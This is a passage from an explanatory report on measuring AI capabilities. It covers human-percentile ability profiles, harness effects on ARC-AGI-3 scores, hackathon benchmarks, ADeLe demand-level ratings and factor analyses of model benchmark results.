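The scores use different units, so the evaluator first converts each into standard deviations from the human average. For the target words this is (45 − 40) / 5 = 1, and for the rare changes it is (55 − 70) / 10 = −1.5. The average of the two is −0.25. The evaluator then calculates the same average for every person and counts how many are below −0.25. If 380 of the 1,000 are, the system outperforms 38% of people on attention.

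The result hides a large difference between the tests. If human scores follow a bell curve, the system outperforms about 84% of people at finding target words and only about 7% at noticing rare changes. Burnell and colleagues consider averaging the simplest option and suggest that item response theory could give more robust results. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that use the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability.

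Google DeepMind also wants every estimate to include its uncertainty. With a sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error from sampling is about 3 percentage points either way, and with 100 it is about 10. The system's own inconsistency can matter more. If its average on the attention tests varied from −0.5 to 0 between runs, its position among people would vary from roughly 27% to 50%, depending on how closely people's scores on the two tests correlate. Google DeepMind has since released a consistency benchmark of 544 prompts, which test whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

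Because percentiles are ranks, they can exaggerate small differences. If most people score between 95% and 99% on an easy perception test, a system that scores 94% will outperform hardly anyone, even though it is nearly as good as they are. A system that already outperforms the whole sample also cannot rise any further, so the profile would not show a model's progress from difficult school mathematics to research mathematics if few people in the sample could do either.

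Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the human median on all ten faculties as able to match at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the system need not outperform half of the sample on all ten at once. If the faculties were unrelated in people, a system exactly at the median would outperform one person in 1,024, or (½)¹⁰, on every faculty. Human abilities do correlate, so the share would be larger. It would be about 9% if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve.

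The 99th percentile on all ten faculties is a far stronger result. At most 1% of people beat such a system on any given faculty, so at most 10% beat it on at least one. The system therefore outperforms at least 90% of people on all ten. Burnell and colleagues also considered requiring a system to match the best score in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

### What counts as an ability

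The framework evaluates what a system accomplishes, whatever mechanism it uses. Evaluators can therefore compare systems with very different designs without access to their internal workings, which developers often keep secret. However, a system can reach a right answer through a shortcut, as Clever Hans did. Private questions and varied formats reduce this risk but do not eliminate it.

Burnell and colleagues do not follow the principle entirely. They say that automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning, which is a claim about mechanism. If a system solves every logic problem by matching patterns, an evaluator who looks only at its answers has to credit it with reasoning. They also list generating internal thoughts as an ability, though they concede that it may be impossible to evaluate.

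Google DeepMind does not count speed as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but recommends measuring it on every kind of task. A system that books a flight in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours, and a self-driving car that identifies a hazard too late has not really succeeded. This seems better than giving speed a tenth of the total score, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, because a buyer can see where a system is slow and judge whether that matters.

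Burnell and colleagues do not count creativity as a faculty either. People often define a creative product as one that is new and good, but they disagree about what is good, especially when the product is unlike anything before it. Burnell and colleagues would instead test related abilities, including cognitive flexibility and the discovery of new scientific hypotheses. When they discuss creativity, they say that flexibility includes producing many distinct ideas, but their full taxonomy defines it only as switching between tasks, concepts or ways of thinking. An evaluator who followed that definition could miss that a system has few ideas.

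The framework does not cover propensities, or what a system tends to do, although its list of social skills includes deception and persuasion. A high score for deception would mean that a system can mislead people, not that it is inclined to. In practice, propensities are hard to keep out of ability scores. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, an account by one of the hackathon's winners, suggests measuring a model's confidence by having it bet on its answers. Suppose a right answer wins one dollar, a wrong answer loses three, and the model can decline to answer. A model that maximises its expected winnings should answer only if it is more than 75% sure, because at 75% its expected winnings are zero (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0). A cautious model might decline even when it is 85% sure, and an evaluator would mistake its caution for poor knowledge of its own abilities.

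Something similar seems to happen in poker. In *Agentic Evaluations at Scale* (Kang and Aaron, 2026), which describes Kaggle's contests between models, Aaron says that some newer models play poker worse than older ones because they are more risk-averse.

### Testing a model or a whole system

A product such as a chatbot consists of a model and the software around it, known as a harness, which can give the model instructions, tools and stored information. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts work, the parts may be impossible to separate, and a result for the model alone may not predict how the product performs.

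Burnell and colleagues admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can look up historical events online, a history quiz measures its ability to search rather than its memory. They would decide such cases test by test and, at a minimum, give the human participants the same tools.

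GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the harness can matter. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In a second set-up, software preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize's headline scores for the two set-ups, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different settings for reasoning effort (how much a model reasons before it acts), but the gap between the set-ups is large at every setting.

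| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with its reasoning preserved than at the highest setting in the standard set-up. Because the model could reuse earlier work instead of repeating it, the 99.9% score cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the best standard score.

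An evaluator who saw only the standard results might have recorded a serious weakness in planning or learning. The results in the other column make it more likely that Astra's main problem was losing information between requests. ARC Prize both preserved the reasoning and added compaction, so the results do not show how much each change contributed.

Neither set-up quite matches the conditions for the human players. People remember why they made their last move without writing it down, so the set-up with preserved reasoning is the closer match in that respect. But the human players had no scratch pad, while Astra could keep written notes even in the standard set-up. ARC Prize's finding that Astra usually needed fewer actions than people comes from the set-up with preserved reasoning. The human figure for each level is the median number of actions among only those players who completed it.

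Burnell and colleagues' approach would favour the higher score if the software that preserves reasoning is part of the product people use. ARC Prize plans to keep publishing both scores. The standard set-up lets readers compare developers under identical conditions, and the developer-specific set-up shows what a model can do with features its developer designed for it. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 reached its score with the developer-specific software, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 99.9%, not Astra's 62.7%.

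Disputes over harnesses have arisen on more than one benchmark. Kang says an AI company objected to its model's results on a benchmark that Kaggle had published with a competitor. The company reran the test and reported a much better score, but it had used compaction, which Kaggle had not switched on for any model.

### What the hackathon produced

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a hackathon, with $200,000 in prizes, to create tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. They thought these five faculties had the fewest good tests. Entrants had a month to build a benchmark and try it on a range of leading models.

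Turn Bench, a set of simple games described in *Designing Games for LLMs*, won a prize for executive functions. In the farm games, a player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically. The goal changes partway through, so the player may need to abandon the original plan. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five days building a farm it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, but decided it had to finish what it had started and kept building.

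In the battle games, a player must find out which creatures work against which opponents. The model Qwen3-30B found an ideal match on its third turn, then wasted about ten turns checking inferior ones. By the time it committed to a choice, the rules had reversed. According to the winner's account, the cause was a combination of weak working memory and poor flexibility. Both are executive functions in Google DeepMind's framework, but a developer trying to fix the problem would need separate tests to find out which was responsible.

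Five people tried the games and found them trivial, which suggests that the games are easy for people, but that sample is far too small to place a model at a percentile. The winner also acknowledges that Turn Bench doesn't closely resemble real work or show that results hold up when the prompts change.

*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry, which tests planning by asking models to schedule employees' shifts. A conventional program calculates the best possible schedule, and each model gets a score from 0 to 100 for how close it comes. Models averaged 81.5 on small problems, 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones, which had up to 3,360 shift assignments. Claude Opus 4.6 was fourth overall but second on the large problems, so the ranking depends partly on problem size. Large schedules also require a model to track many constraints and produce a long answer without mistakes,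 so a low score may not result from poor planning alone.

*AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech and a less reliable source, reports that one of the grand prizes went to Eros GenAI for GAUGE, a benchmark of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also reports complaints on the forum Hacker News that another winning entry was obviously AI-generated. Even if it was, the benchmark could still be a valid test, and researchers could check this by comparing its results with other measures of the same ability.

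The hackathon's openness conflicts with the protocol's requirement for private questions. Kang describes open-source results as part of the purpose of such contests, but developers can train on anything public. Software generates the scheduling benchmark's examples, so an evaluator can reduce this problem by producing new ones for each test. A developer could still train a model on thousands of similar schedules, which would improve its score without necessarily making it better at other kinds of planning.

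Each of the two benchmarks measures a single faculty, but a complete profile requires tests of all ten, with a large human sample for each. The three profiles that Burnell and colleagues published with the framework are illustrations that use hypothetical AI systems and hypothetical human scores. At the time, they were still working with academic researchers to build the private tests needed for a real profile.

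## Rating the demands of tasks to infer the abilities of models

An evaluator can also build an ability profile without testing a sample of people. In ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels), Zhou and colleagues rate how much of each ability a question requires, then find the level at which a model starts to fail. This puts the model's abilities on the same scale as the questions' demands, just as a high jumper's best jump and the bar are both measured in metres. A model's scores depend only on its own answers, so they stay the same when developers release new models.

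### Eighteen rubrics

Each of ADeLe's 18 rubrics is a written guide to rating questions on one dimension. It defines six levels, from 0 (the question does not require the ability) to 5 or above (it requires a very high level of the ability), and gives three sample questions for each level. Eleven rubrics cover abilities adapted from Hernández-Orallo and Vold's list, and five cover knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover extraneous demands, which make a question harder without requiring more ability or knowledge.

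The table shows how Zhou and colleagues rated three questions: one about population, one about Baron Todd and one about a 58-year-old male patient.

| Dimension | What it covers | Population | Baron Todd | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and scan | Finding particular elements in a body of information | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Verbal comprehension | Understanding text | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Verbal expression | Putting ideas into words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
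| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Forming concepts; induction and analogy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Identifying relevant information | Recognising what helps to solve the task | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Critical thinking processes | Monitoring and directing one's own thinking | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Recognising the limits of one's knowledge | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mind modelling and social cognition | Working out what others believe, want or feel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
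| Logical reasoning | Applying rules to premises | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers and quantities | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Spatio-physical reasoning | Understanding space and how objects interact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Applied sciences | Knowledge of fields such as medicine and law | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Everyday knowledge | What most people in a society pick up | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal sciences | Knowledge of fields such as mathematics | 1 | 0 | 2 |
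| Natural sciences | Knowledge of fields such as chemistry | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Social sciences and humanities | Knowledge of fields such as history | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Atypicality | How unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Volume | How long a competent person would need | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Guilford's painted block would fall under spatio-physical reasoning on this list. But the rubrics apply only to text, so there are none for vision or hearing.

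Atypicality matters because a model may have memorised a common question. Volume can make a model look less able than it is. If an exercise has ten easy additions and the model must get all ten right, it has more chances to make a mistake, even though no single addition is harder. A nineteenth rating, unguessability, gives the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

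### What a level means

Zhou and colleagues want each level to mean the same thing on every scale. Their rule of thumb is that about one person in 10 can answer a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question and one in 10,000 a level 5 question. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 run roughly from elementary school to graduate study. Zhou and colleagues based the levels on education statistics and their own judgement, and did not test the questions on a sample of people.

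Some of their ratings clearly break this rule. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest this could be level 4 for mind modelling, which would mean that one person in 1,000 gets it right, but most five-year-olds do. Their checks on the ratings also include a multiple-choice question about how to serve court papers on a university. People and the language model both rated it level 5 for social sciences, or one person in 10,000, but far more than one in 10,000 people in the United States are lawyers.

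Such errors do little harm within one scale, as long as harder questions get higher ratings. They matter more when someone compares scores on different scales. If a small child can reach level 4 in mind modelling but level 4 in natural sciences requires a university education, a model that scores 4 on both is much stronger in science.

### A language model as the rater

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each question on each rubric, reasoning step by step before giving a whole number from 0 to 5. It produced nearly 290,000 ratings for 16,108 questions. People took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one rubric, so one person would have needed roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours to do the same work.

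To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the study's authors rated a sample of 900 questions, 50 for each dimension, with three people rating each question. When their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the question until they agreed. For smaller differences, they took the majority view. Zhou and colleagues then compared this consensus with GPT-4o's ratings, using an index on which 1 means identical ratings and 0 means no more agreement than random ratings would produce. The average was 0.86, and the lowest value, for applied sciences, was 0.75. Researchers usually consider anything above 0.7 good. Before their discussion, the human raters agreed with one another slightly less, at 0.83.

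These agreement figures may be slightly inflated. The raters co-wrote the study, so they probably understood the rubrics better than outsiders would. For mind modelling and spatio-physical reasoning, more than half of the sampled questions did not require the ability at all, and it is easy to agree that such questions score zero.

When GPT-4o and the human raters disagreed by two levels or more, GPT-4o gave the higher rating in every case that Zhou and colleagues report. It rated a question about the results of fertilisation at level 4 for applied sciences, while the human raters gave it a 0, presumably because they considered it natural science. If the rater consistently overstates what questions require, models will seem more able than they are.

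GPT-4o rated the tasks and was also one of the models tested, which looks circular. Prunty and colleagues, who used the same method in their workplace study, reply that the rater only applies rubrics written by human experts, which is different from answering the questions. Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 as the rater made little difference. Agreement was 0.83, and the predictions were almost as good. A much smaller Llama model did worse, with an agreement of 0.74.

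Zhou and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o tended to fail the questions on which its ratings differed from the human consensus. The average correlation was close to zero (−0.06), but correlations on individual dimensions ranged from −0.35 to 0.38. With only about 50 questions per dimension, some of that spread is chance. Using a different language model as the rater cannot rule out a misjudgement that all language models share, so the comparison with people is the more important check.

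### From answers to an ability score

To measure how a model's success changes with one kind of demand, an evaluator has to keep other demands from interfering. ADeLe therefore uses a question for a given dimension only if none of the question's other demands is rated higher. All three questions in the table are rated 2 for identifying relevant information, but only the population question counts towards a model's success rate at that level. A model might fail the Baron Todd question because of one of the three demands rated 3, or the patient question because it requires more medical knowledge than the model has.

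The rule allows ties, so the Baron Todd question counts towards attention, everyday knowledge and atypicality, all at level 3. A model that has the relevant knowledge but misses a detail in the text will lose credit for everyday knowledge too. Zhou and colleagues accept this because very few questions in existing benchmarks require only one ability. The rule also compares ratings across scales, so any scale with inflated levels will seem to dominate too many questions.

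For each dimension, the evaluator plots the model's success rate at each demand level and fits a falling S-shaped curve. The ability score is the level at which success falls to 50%. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scores 4.3 for natural sciences, based on 3,785 questions, of which it answered 62% correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that filling the test with copies of the 699 level 5 questions would lower the average below 40%, but the ability score would still be 4.3.

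Strictly, the score is the area under the curve. This is almost the same as the halfway level for a model that rarely fails easy questions, but the two can differ for some weak models that fail many of them. Unlike the halfway level, the area cannot be negative.

Some models have ability scores above 5 because they still answer more than half of the level 5 questions correctly. There are no questions above that level, so Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero at level 20 and use the curve to estimate success between the two levels. A score of 7 therefore depends heavily on this assumption.

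### From an ability score to a chance of success

The simplest way to turn a score into a prediction uses only the difference between ability and demand:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

Here p is the chance of success, a is the model's ability, d is the demand of the question and e is about 2.718. When ability equals demand, p is one half.

The patient question has a demand of 4 for natural sciences, and Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3. The difference is 0.3, so the model's chance of success is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3)), or about 57%. Its chance would be 91% at level 2, 79% at level 3 and 33% at level 5.

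But the patient question also has a demand of 5 for applied sciences. Assuming the model's ability there is also 4.3, its chance of success on that dimension is 33%. This is a better rough estimate for the whole question than 57%, because knowing the chemistry does not make up for not knowing the medicine. A full prediction has to combine all 18 dimensions, and the result depends on how the evaluator combines them.

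The study's 3,785 natural science questions included 57 at level 2, 663 at level 3, 2,366 at level 4 and 699 at level 5. For this mix, the formula predicts an average success rate of about 57%, and the actual rate was 62%. This is quite close for a prediction based on one number about the model, but that number, the ability score, was calculated from the same questions, which makes a close match more likely. The formula also assumes that success falls equally steeply on every dimension. In the study, success fell steeply as demands on attention rose, but much more gradually as demands on knowledge of social sciences rose.

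### Model size and reasoning training

Zhou and colleagues took their questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, most of them published at AI conferences in 2024. They gave the questions to 15 models: six from OpenAI, five Llama models from Meta and four small models that DeepSeek distilled from its larger model R1 by training them on R1's output. Two language models marked the answers, and a person who checked 100 of the marks found 98 correct.

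Knowledge depended mainly on model size. Very large models scored high, while small and distilled ones scored lower. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better in logical and quantitative reasoning, as one would expect, but also in identifying relevant information and in mind modelling. These gains appeared even in a distilled model with 7 billion parameters. A developer could conclude that a small reasoning model is a reasonable choice for a task that supplies all the necessary facts, but a poor one for a task that relies on the model's own knowledge.

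In both the Llama and the DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly better than the second largest on nearly every dimension. Benchmark percentages could not have shown this clearly, because they also level off as a model approaches a perfect score. However, each comparison involves only two models, which may have differed in more than size.

All 15 models date from early 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15, already answered 84% of the questions correctly. A current model would probably make so few mistakes that its curves would depend mostly on the assumption about level 20. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics, covering levels 5 to 10 and above, for the questions that now get the top rating.

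In a summary for Microsoft, the ADeLe Team reports that GPT-5 also improved on standard models in logic, mathematics and interpreting what users want, but gives no ability scores for the model. Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems in 2026, using their own list of capabilities. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of the Nature study's co-authors, anticipates similar scales for propensities, which could help evaluate alignment.

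### Few social and spatial questions

The finding about mind modelling is weaker than the others because only about 340 questions count towards that dimension, compared with more than 7,000 for applied sciences. Only 13 of the mind modelling questions are at level 5, including one about a celebrity who is the subject of gossip. If she stays silent, the public will believe the rumours, and if she denies them, they will spread further. The model has to choose the conclusion that must be true, which is that she cannot stop the gossip from damaging her reputation.

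A model can deduce the answer to this question about people from the stated facts, without working out what anyone believes or wants. If many other questions are like it, reasoning training may have improved the models' logic rather than their understanding of other minds. A better test would include conversations where a model must notice a misunderstanding that nobody has pointed out.

Spatio-physical reasoning has more questions, about 620, but only eight at level 2. Zhou and colleagues report that it is also the only dimension on which the models did not do worse as demands rose. If success does not fall as demand rises, the demand level at which a model succeeds half the time means very little. The ratings might be wrong, or there might be too few easy questions to compare with the hard ones. Either way, an evaluator should not rely on these spatial scores when choosing a model to plan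 a warehouse layout.

Zhou and colleagues selected the benchmarks to represent what AI researchers were using, so these gaps partly reflect gaps in the field's own testing. They also excluded tasks that require long written answers or have several valid solutions, because these are hard to mark automatically. This helps explain why verbal expression has just one question at level 5.

### Predicting success on new questions

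For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model instead of using the simple formula. Each predictor learned from the model's past successes and failures how a question's 19 ratings relate to the chance of success. They compared this approach with two predictors that used the question's wording instead of its ratings. One was a language model that they fine-tuned, or trained further, for this purpose, and the other used a numerical summary of the words.

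The table below gives each method's AUROC, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The averages give more weight to more accurate models.

| New questions from | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Summary of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
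| Unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the predictor based on the ratings did no better than the fine-tuned language model. Once GPT-4o had produced the ratings, though, training the predictor took four seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics chip for the language model. The advantage of the ratings grew as the questions became less familiar. A predictor that relies on wording can learn that a model does badly on questions that mention molecules, but this doesn't help to predict how the model will do on a law exam. Ratings of the demand for logical reasoning can help, because both kinds of question can require it.

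The predicted probabilities were also close to actual success rates, differing by about one percentage point on average on familiar tasks and about four on unfamiliar benchmarks. Deciding which answers a person should check requires accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking.

Predictions worsened most for reasoning models on unfamiliar benchmarks. The AUROC for o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71, while for GPT-4o it fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions and to gaps in the combinations of demands that the benchmarks cover. The result calls for caution because current models are more similar to o1 than to GPT-4o.

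The ADeLe Team's summary for Microsoft gives a prediction accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. The number matches GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, which measures how well the method ranks questions, not the percentage of predictions that were right.

### What the benchmarks measured

Demand ratings can also show whether a benchmark measures what its designers intended. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, a benchmark lacks sensitivity if its questions do not cover a wide range of levels on the intended ability, and it lacks specificity if they also make varied demands on other abilities. The Civil Service Examination benchmark, for example, lacks specificity because it is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but its questions also make considerable demands on most other dimensions. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time lack sensitivity because they cover only a narrow range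 of difficulty.

For each of 14 benchmarks, the ADeLe Team listed the dimensions that the benchmark claimed to measure and those it did measure. The benchmark's score was the share of all the listed dimensions that appeared on both lists. The highest score was 40%, for the science benchmark SciBench. Nine benchmarks scored zero, including those based on the SAT and LSAT, American admission tests for colleges and law schools. A benchmark can score zero even if its questions require the intended ability, because they may cover too few levels of it.

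These ratings help explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. One of DeepSeek's distilled models, for example, could reason, but only up to a certain level. It scored close to 100% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose reasoning demands are at the low end of the scale. On a benchmark called OlymMATH, it scored 61.8% on the easy part, where the demands are mostly around level 3, and 13.3% on the hard part, where they are mostly around level 4.

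A difference of one level does not obviously explain the whole drop on OlymMATH. Under the simple formula, it would reduce a 62% chance of success to about 37%, not to 13%. Zhou and colleagues say that this model's success falls most steeply at about this level, but they also find slightly higher atypicality and volume in the hard part, which may have contributed to the drop.

Other benchmarks became harder without requiring more reasoning. GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, places its highest demands on knowledge and requires reasoning at around level 3. Developers nonetheless often cite it as evidence that their models reason well. GPQA Diamond, a harder subset, requires slightly less reasoning than the full set.

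*The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely discussed 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues, concluded that reasoning models could not really reason because they failed at large versions of puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Zhou and colleagues found that enlarging the puzzles mainly increased their volume, while the reasoning demands stayed at about levels 2 to 4.

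The arithmetic supports treating volume as extraneous to reasoning ability. In the Tower of Hanoi, seven discs require 127 moves and ten require 1,023. If a system makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, it will solve the smaller puzzle in 88% of attempts but the larger one in only 36%, although it reasons equally well in both. Still, it is debatable whether volume is extraneous. Someone who hires an accountant expects them to get through a long set of books without losing track, and would consider that part of the ability.

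### Capabilities for workplace tasks

Prunty and colleagues used the same kind of rubrics to find out which jobs suit which AI systems. They wrote their own list of 18 basic capabilities in four groups: memory, executive control, understanding objects and space, and social and communicative capabilities. The list leaves out specialist skills. Before profiling the six real systems, they checked that the method could recover the known capabilities of synthetic agents.

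Prunty and colleagues asked the 410 employees how important each capability was, rather than rating work tasks with the same rubrics. Rating tasks would have put their demands on the same scale as a system's capabilities, but employees cannot rate every email and meeting, and few jobs have a ready-made collection of tasks for a language model to rate.

Choosing a system by how important each ability is to a job can give a different result from choosing by the level of each ability the job requires. Suppose a team leader's job depends mostly on planning, but requires only level 2 in planning and level 3 in understanding colleagues (all numbers are invented). System X has level 5 in planning and level 2 in understanding colleagues, while system Y has level 3 in planning and level 4 in understanding colleagues. A ranking that gives most of the weight to planning favours X, but only Y meets both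 requirements.

The systems' performance varied more across capabilities than across model families, and different kinds of work relied on much the same core capabilities. This suggests that a company will often learn more by asking which capabilities a task requires than by comparing suppliers. The overlap between kinds of work also limits the method, because if most jobs have similar weights, the same systems will rank highest for most of them.

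### Levels set by experts

In June 2025 the OECD published its AI Capability Indicators. These also describe AI by levels on several scales, but experts assign the levels. The ADeLe Team considers its method more robust because it uses test results and checks them by prediction, though it accepts that the OECD's approach is simpler and useful to policymakers.

Experts can consider evidence that ADeLe's text questions do not provide, such as how a robot behaves in a cluttered room, and can discount a benchmark result if they suspect the model memorised the answers. But nobody can recalculate an expert's judgement from data or use it to estimate the chance that a model will answer a particular question correctly.

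ADeLe also depends on human judgement, but the people who wrote its rubrics judged what questions require. The OECD's experts judge the AI systems themselves, so they have to repeat the work as new systems appear. Because a question's demands stay the same, an evaluator can reuse the ratings for each new model, at least until the questions become too easy.

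## Whether AI abilities group the way human abilities do

CHC theory groups tests whose scores rise and fall together across people. An evaluator can use its categories just to organize a long list of tasks. But an evaluator who uses a system's high reasoning score to predict how it will do on new reasoning tasks assumes that scores on reasoning tests also rise and fall together across AI systems. Researchers have looked for such groups by running factor analyses on benchmark results, with language models in place of people. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, as Spearman found with people. Researchers disagree about how many factors underlie the scores, and the factors they find only loosely resemble the broad abilities of CHC theory.

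### Factor studies of language models

The earliest studies used models that are now several generations old. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed models released from 2020 to early 2023. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word in a text). Instruction tuning, or further training in following instructions, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) but worse language modelling (−0.50), a pattern that a single general ability would not easily explain.

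Two closely related OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, account for over three quarters of the variation in scores on the reasoning factor, so the factor mostly describes how they differed from the other 27 models. Both scored more than three standard deviations above the average, and no other model scored much more than one above. The three factors also fitted the data poorly by the usual measures, which Burnell and colleagues expected with so few models, although another statistical method produced nearly the same groups.

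Ilić and Gignac (2023) tested CHC categories directly in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. For the published version, they downloaded results from a public repository in March 2024 and assigned 12 tests to four broad abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and domain-specific knowledge. This arrangement failed because, for two of the abilities, the variance that the general factor did not explain was estimated as negative, which is impossible. A general factor plus one smaller factor, which combined knowledge with reading, fitted the scores acceptably.

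The correlations suggest one reason for the failure. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, was supposed to measure fluid reasoning. But it correlated at only 0.45 with an elementary mathematics test in the same category, and at 0.95 with WinoGrande, which Ilić and Gignac had classified as a reading test. The 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues had labelled HellaSwag a test of domain knowledge. CHC categories may not fit language models, or HellaSwag may never have been a test of fluid reasoning. Ilić and Gignac had no figure grids to test fluid reasoning instead. They also had no tests of visual processing, memory or speed, so their study could not show whether those categories hold among models.

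Kearns describes 2024 work by Ruan and colleagues, who wanted to predict performance rather than name abilities. They used principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, to replace many scores with a few weighted totals called components. Within a family of models, such as Llama 3.1, each component's value s followed the equation s = t log(c) + v, where c is the amount of computation used in training, and t and v are constants for that family. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore adds the same amount to s. Ruan and colleagues could use the scores of weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do on more complex tasks.

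Two studies from 2026 again find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though only 19 had results on all five main benchmarks.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
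| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | Exploratory factor analysis | Three factors, 82% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory factor analysis | General factor, 66%, plus a smaller factor |
| Ruan and colleagues, 2024 | 77 | 7 | Principal component analysis | First component, about 80%; first three, 97% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Exploratory factor analysis | One factor, 75% |
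| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal component analysis | First component, 90% |

In people, a general factor typically explains 40% to 50% of the variation. The percentages in the table are not strictly comparable, because principal components also include the errors specific to each test, which factor analysis excludes. But even the lowest figure for a general factor among models is above the typical human range.

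There may also be narrower groups in Krakauer's data. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so he removed the average improvement over time, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, then correlated most strongly with a programming test (0.90), while MATH, a set of competition problems, correlated closely with GPQA's expert science questions (0.86). If the tests had grouped by subject, the two mathematics tests would have paired with each other. Difficulty may have mattered more than subject among these models, but 19 models are too few to be sure.

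Krakauer also subtracts the first component itself, finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, and takes this as a sign of specialisation. Most of this effect comes from the subtraction. When five tests contribute about equally to the component, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model above zero on one test must be below zero on others. The remaining correlations must then average about −0.25, and the average in his data is −0.24.

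### Four axes, with people included

An analysis from August 2026 added groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, to the benchmark results that the research group Epoch AI combines into a single index. Most people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than chance on GPQA, while many models do the opposite. A single scale cannot rank both people and models correctly on both kinds of test, so the analysis used four.

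Each of the four axes takes its name from the benchmarks that depended most on it. Fluid intelligence covers abstract puzzles. Scientific knowledge and reasoning covers chemistry, biology and research-level mathematics. Agentic capabilities covers long practical tasks, such as freelance projects. Legacy question answering covers older benchmarks on which no leading model has been tested recently. The fluid intelligence axis resembles a CHC ability, but the legacy axis mostly reflects when researchers used a benchmark.

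These axes depend partly on the analysts' assumptions. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs produced different axes until the analysts assumed that experts are at least as good as average adults at everything and that new versions of a model tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four runs out of ten placed the human groups differently. The analysis is good evidence that people and models differ along more than one axis, but much weaker evidence that there are four.

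Language models can have jagged profiles even if they have only one to three underlying capabilities, or factors. The ADeLe Team considers it inconsistent to accept both claims, but factors describe how models differ from one another, whereas a jagged profile describes the highs and lows of a single model. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on knowledge and 10, 20 and 30 on spatial puzzles. Every profile is jagged, yet one factor explains all the differences between the models. A study that included only models would not reveal their shared weakness on spatial puzzles.

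### Why the studies disagree

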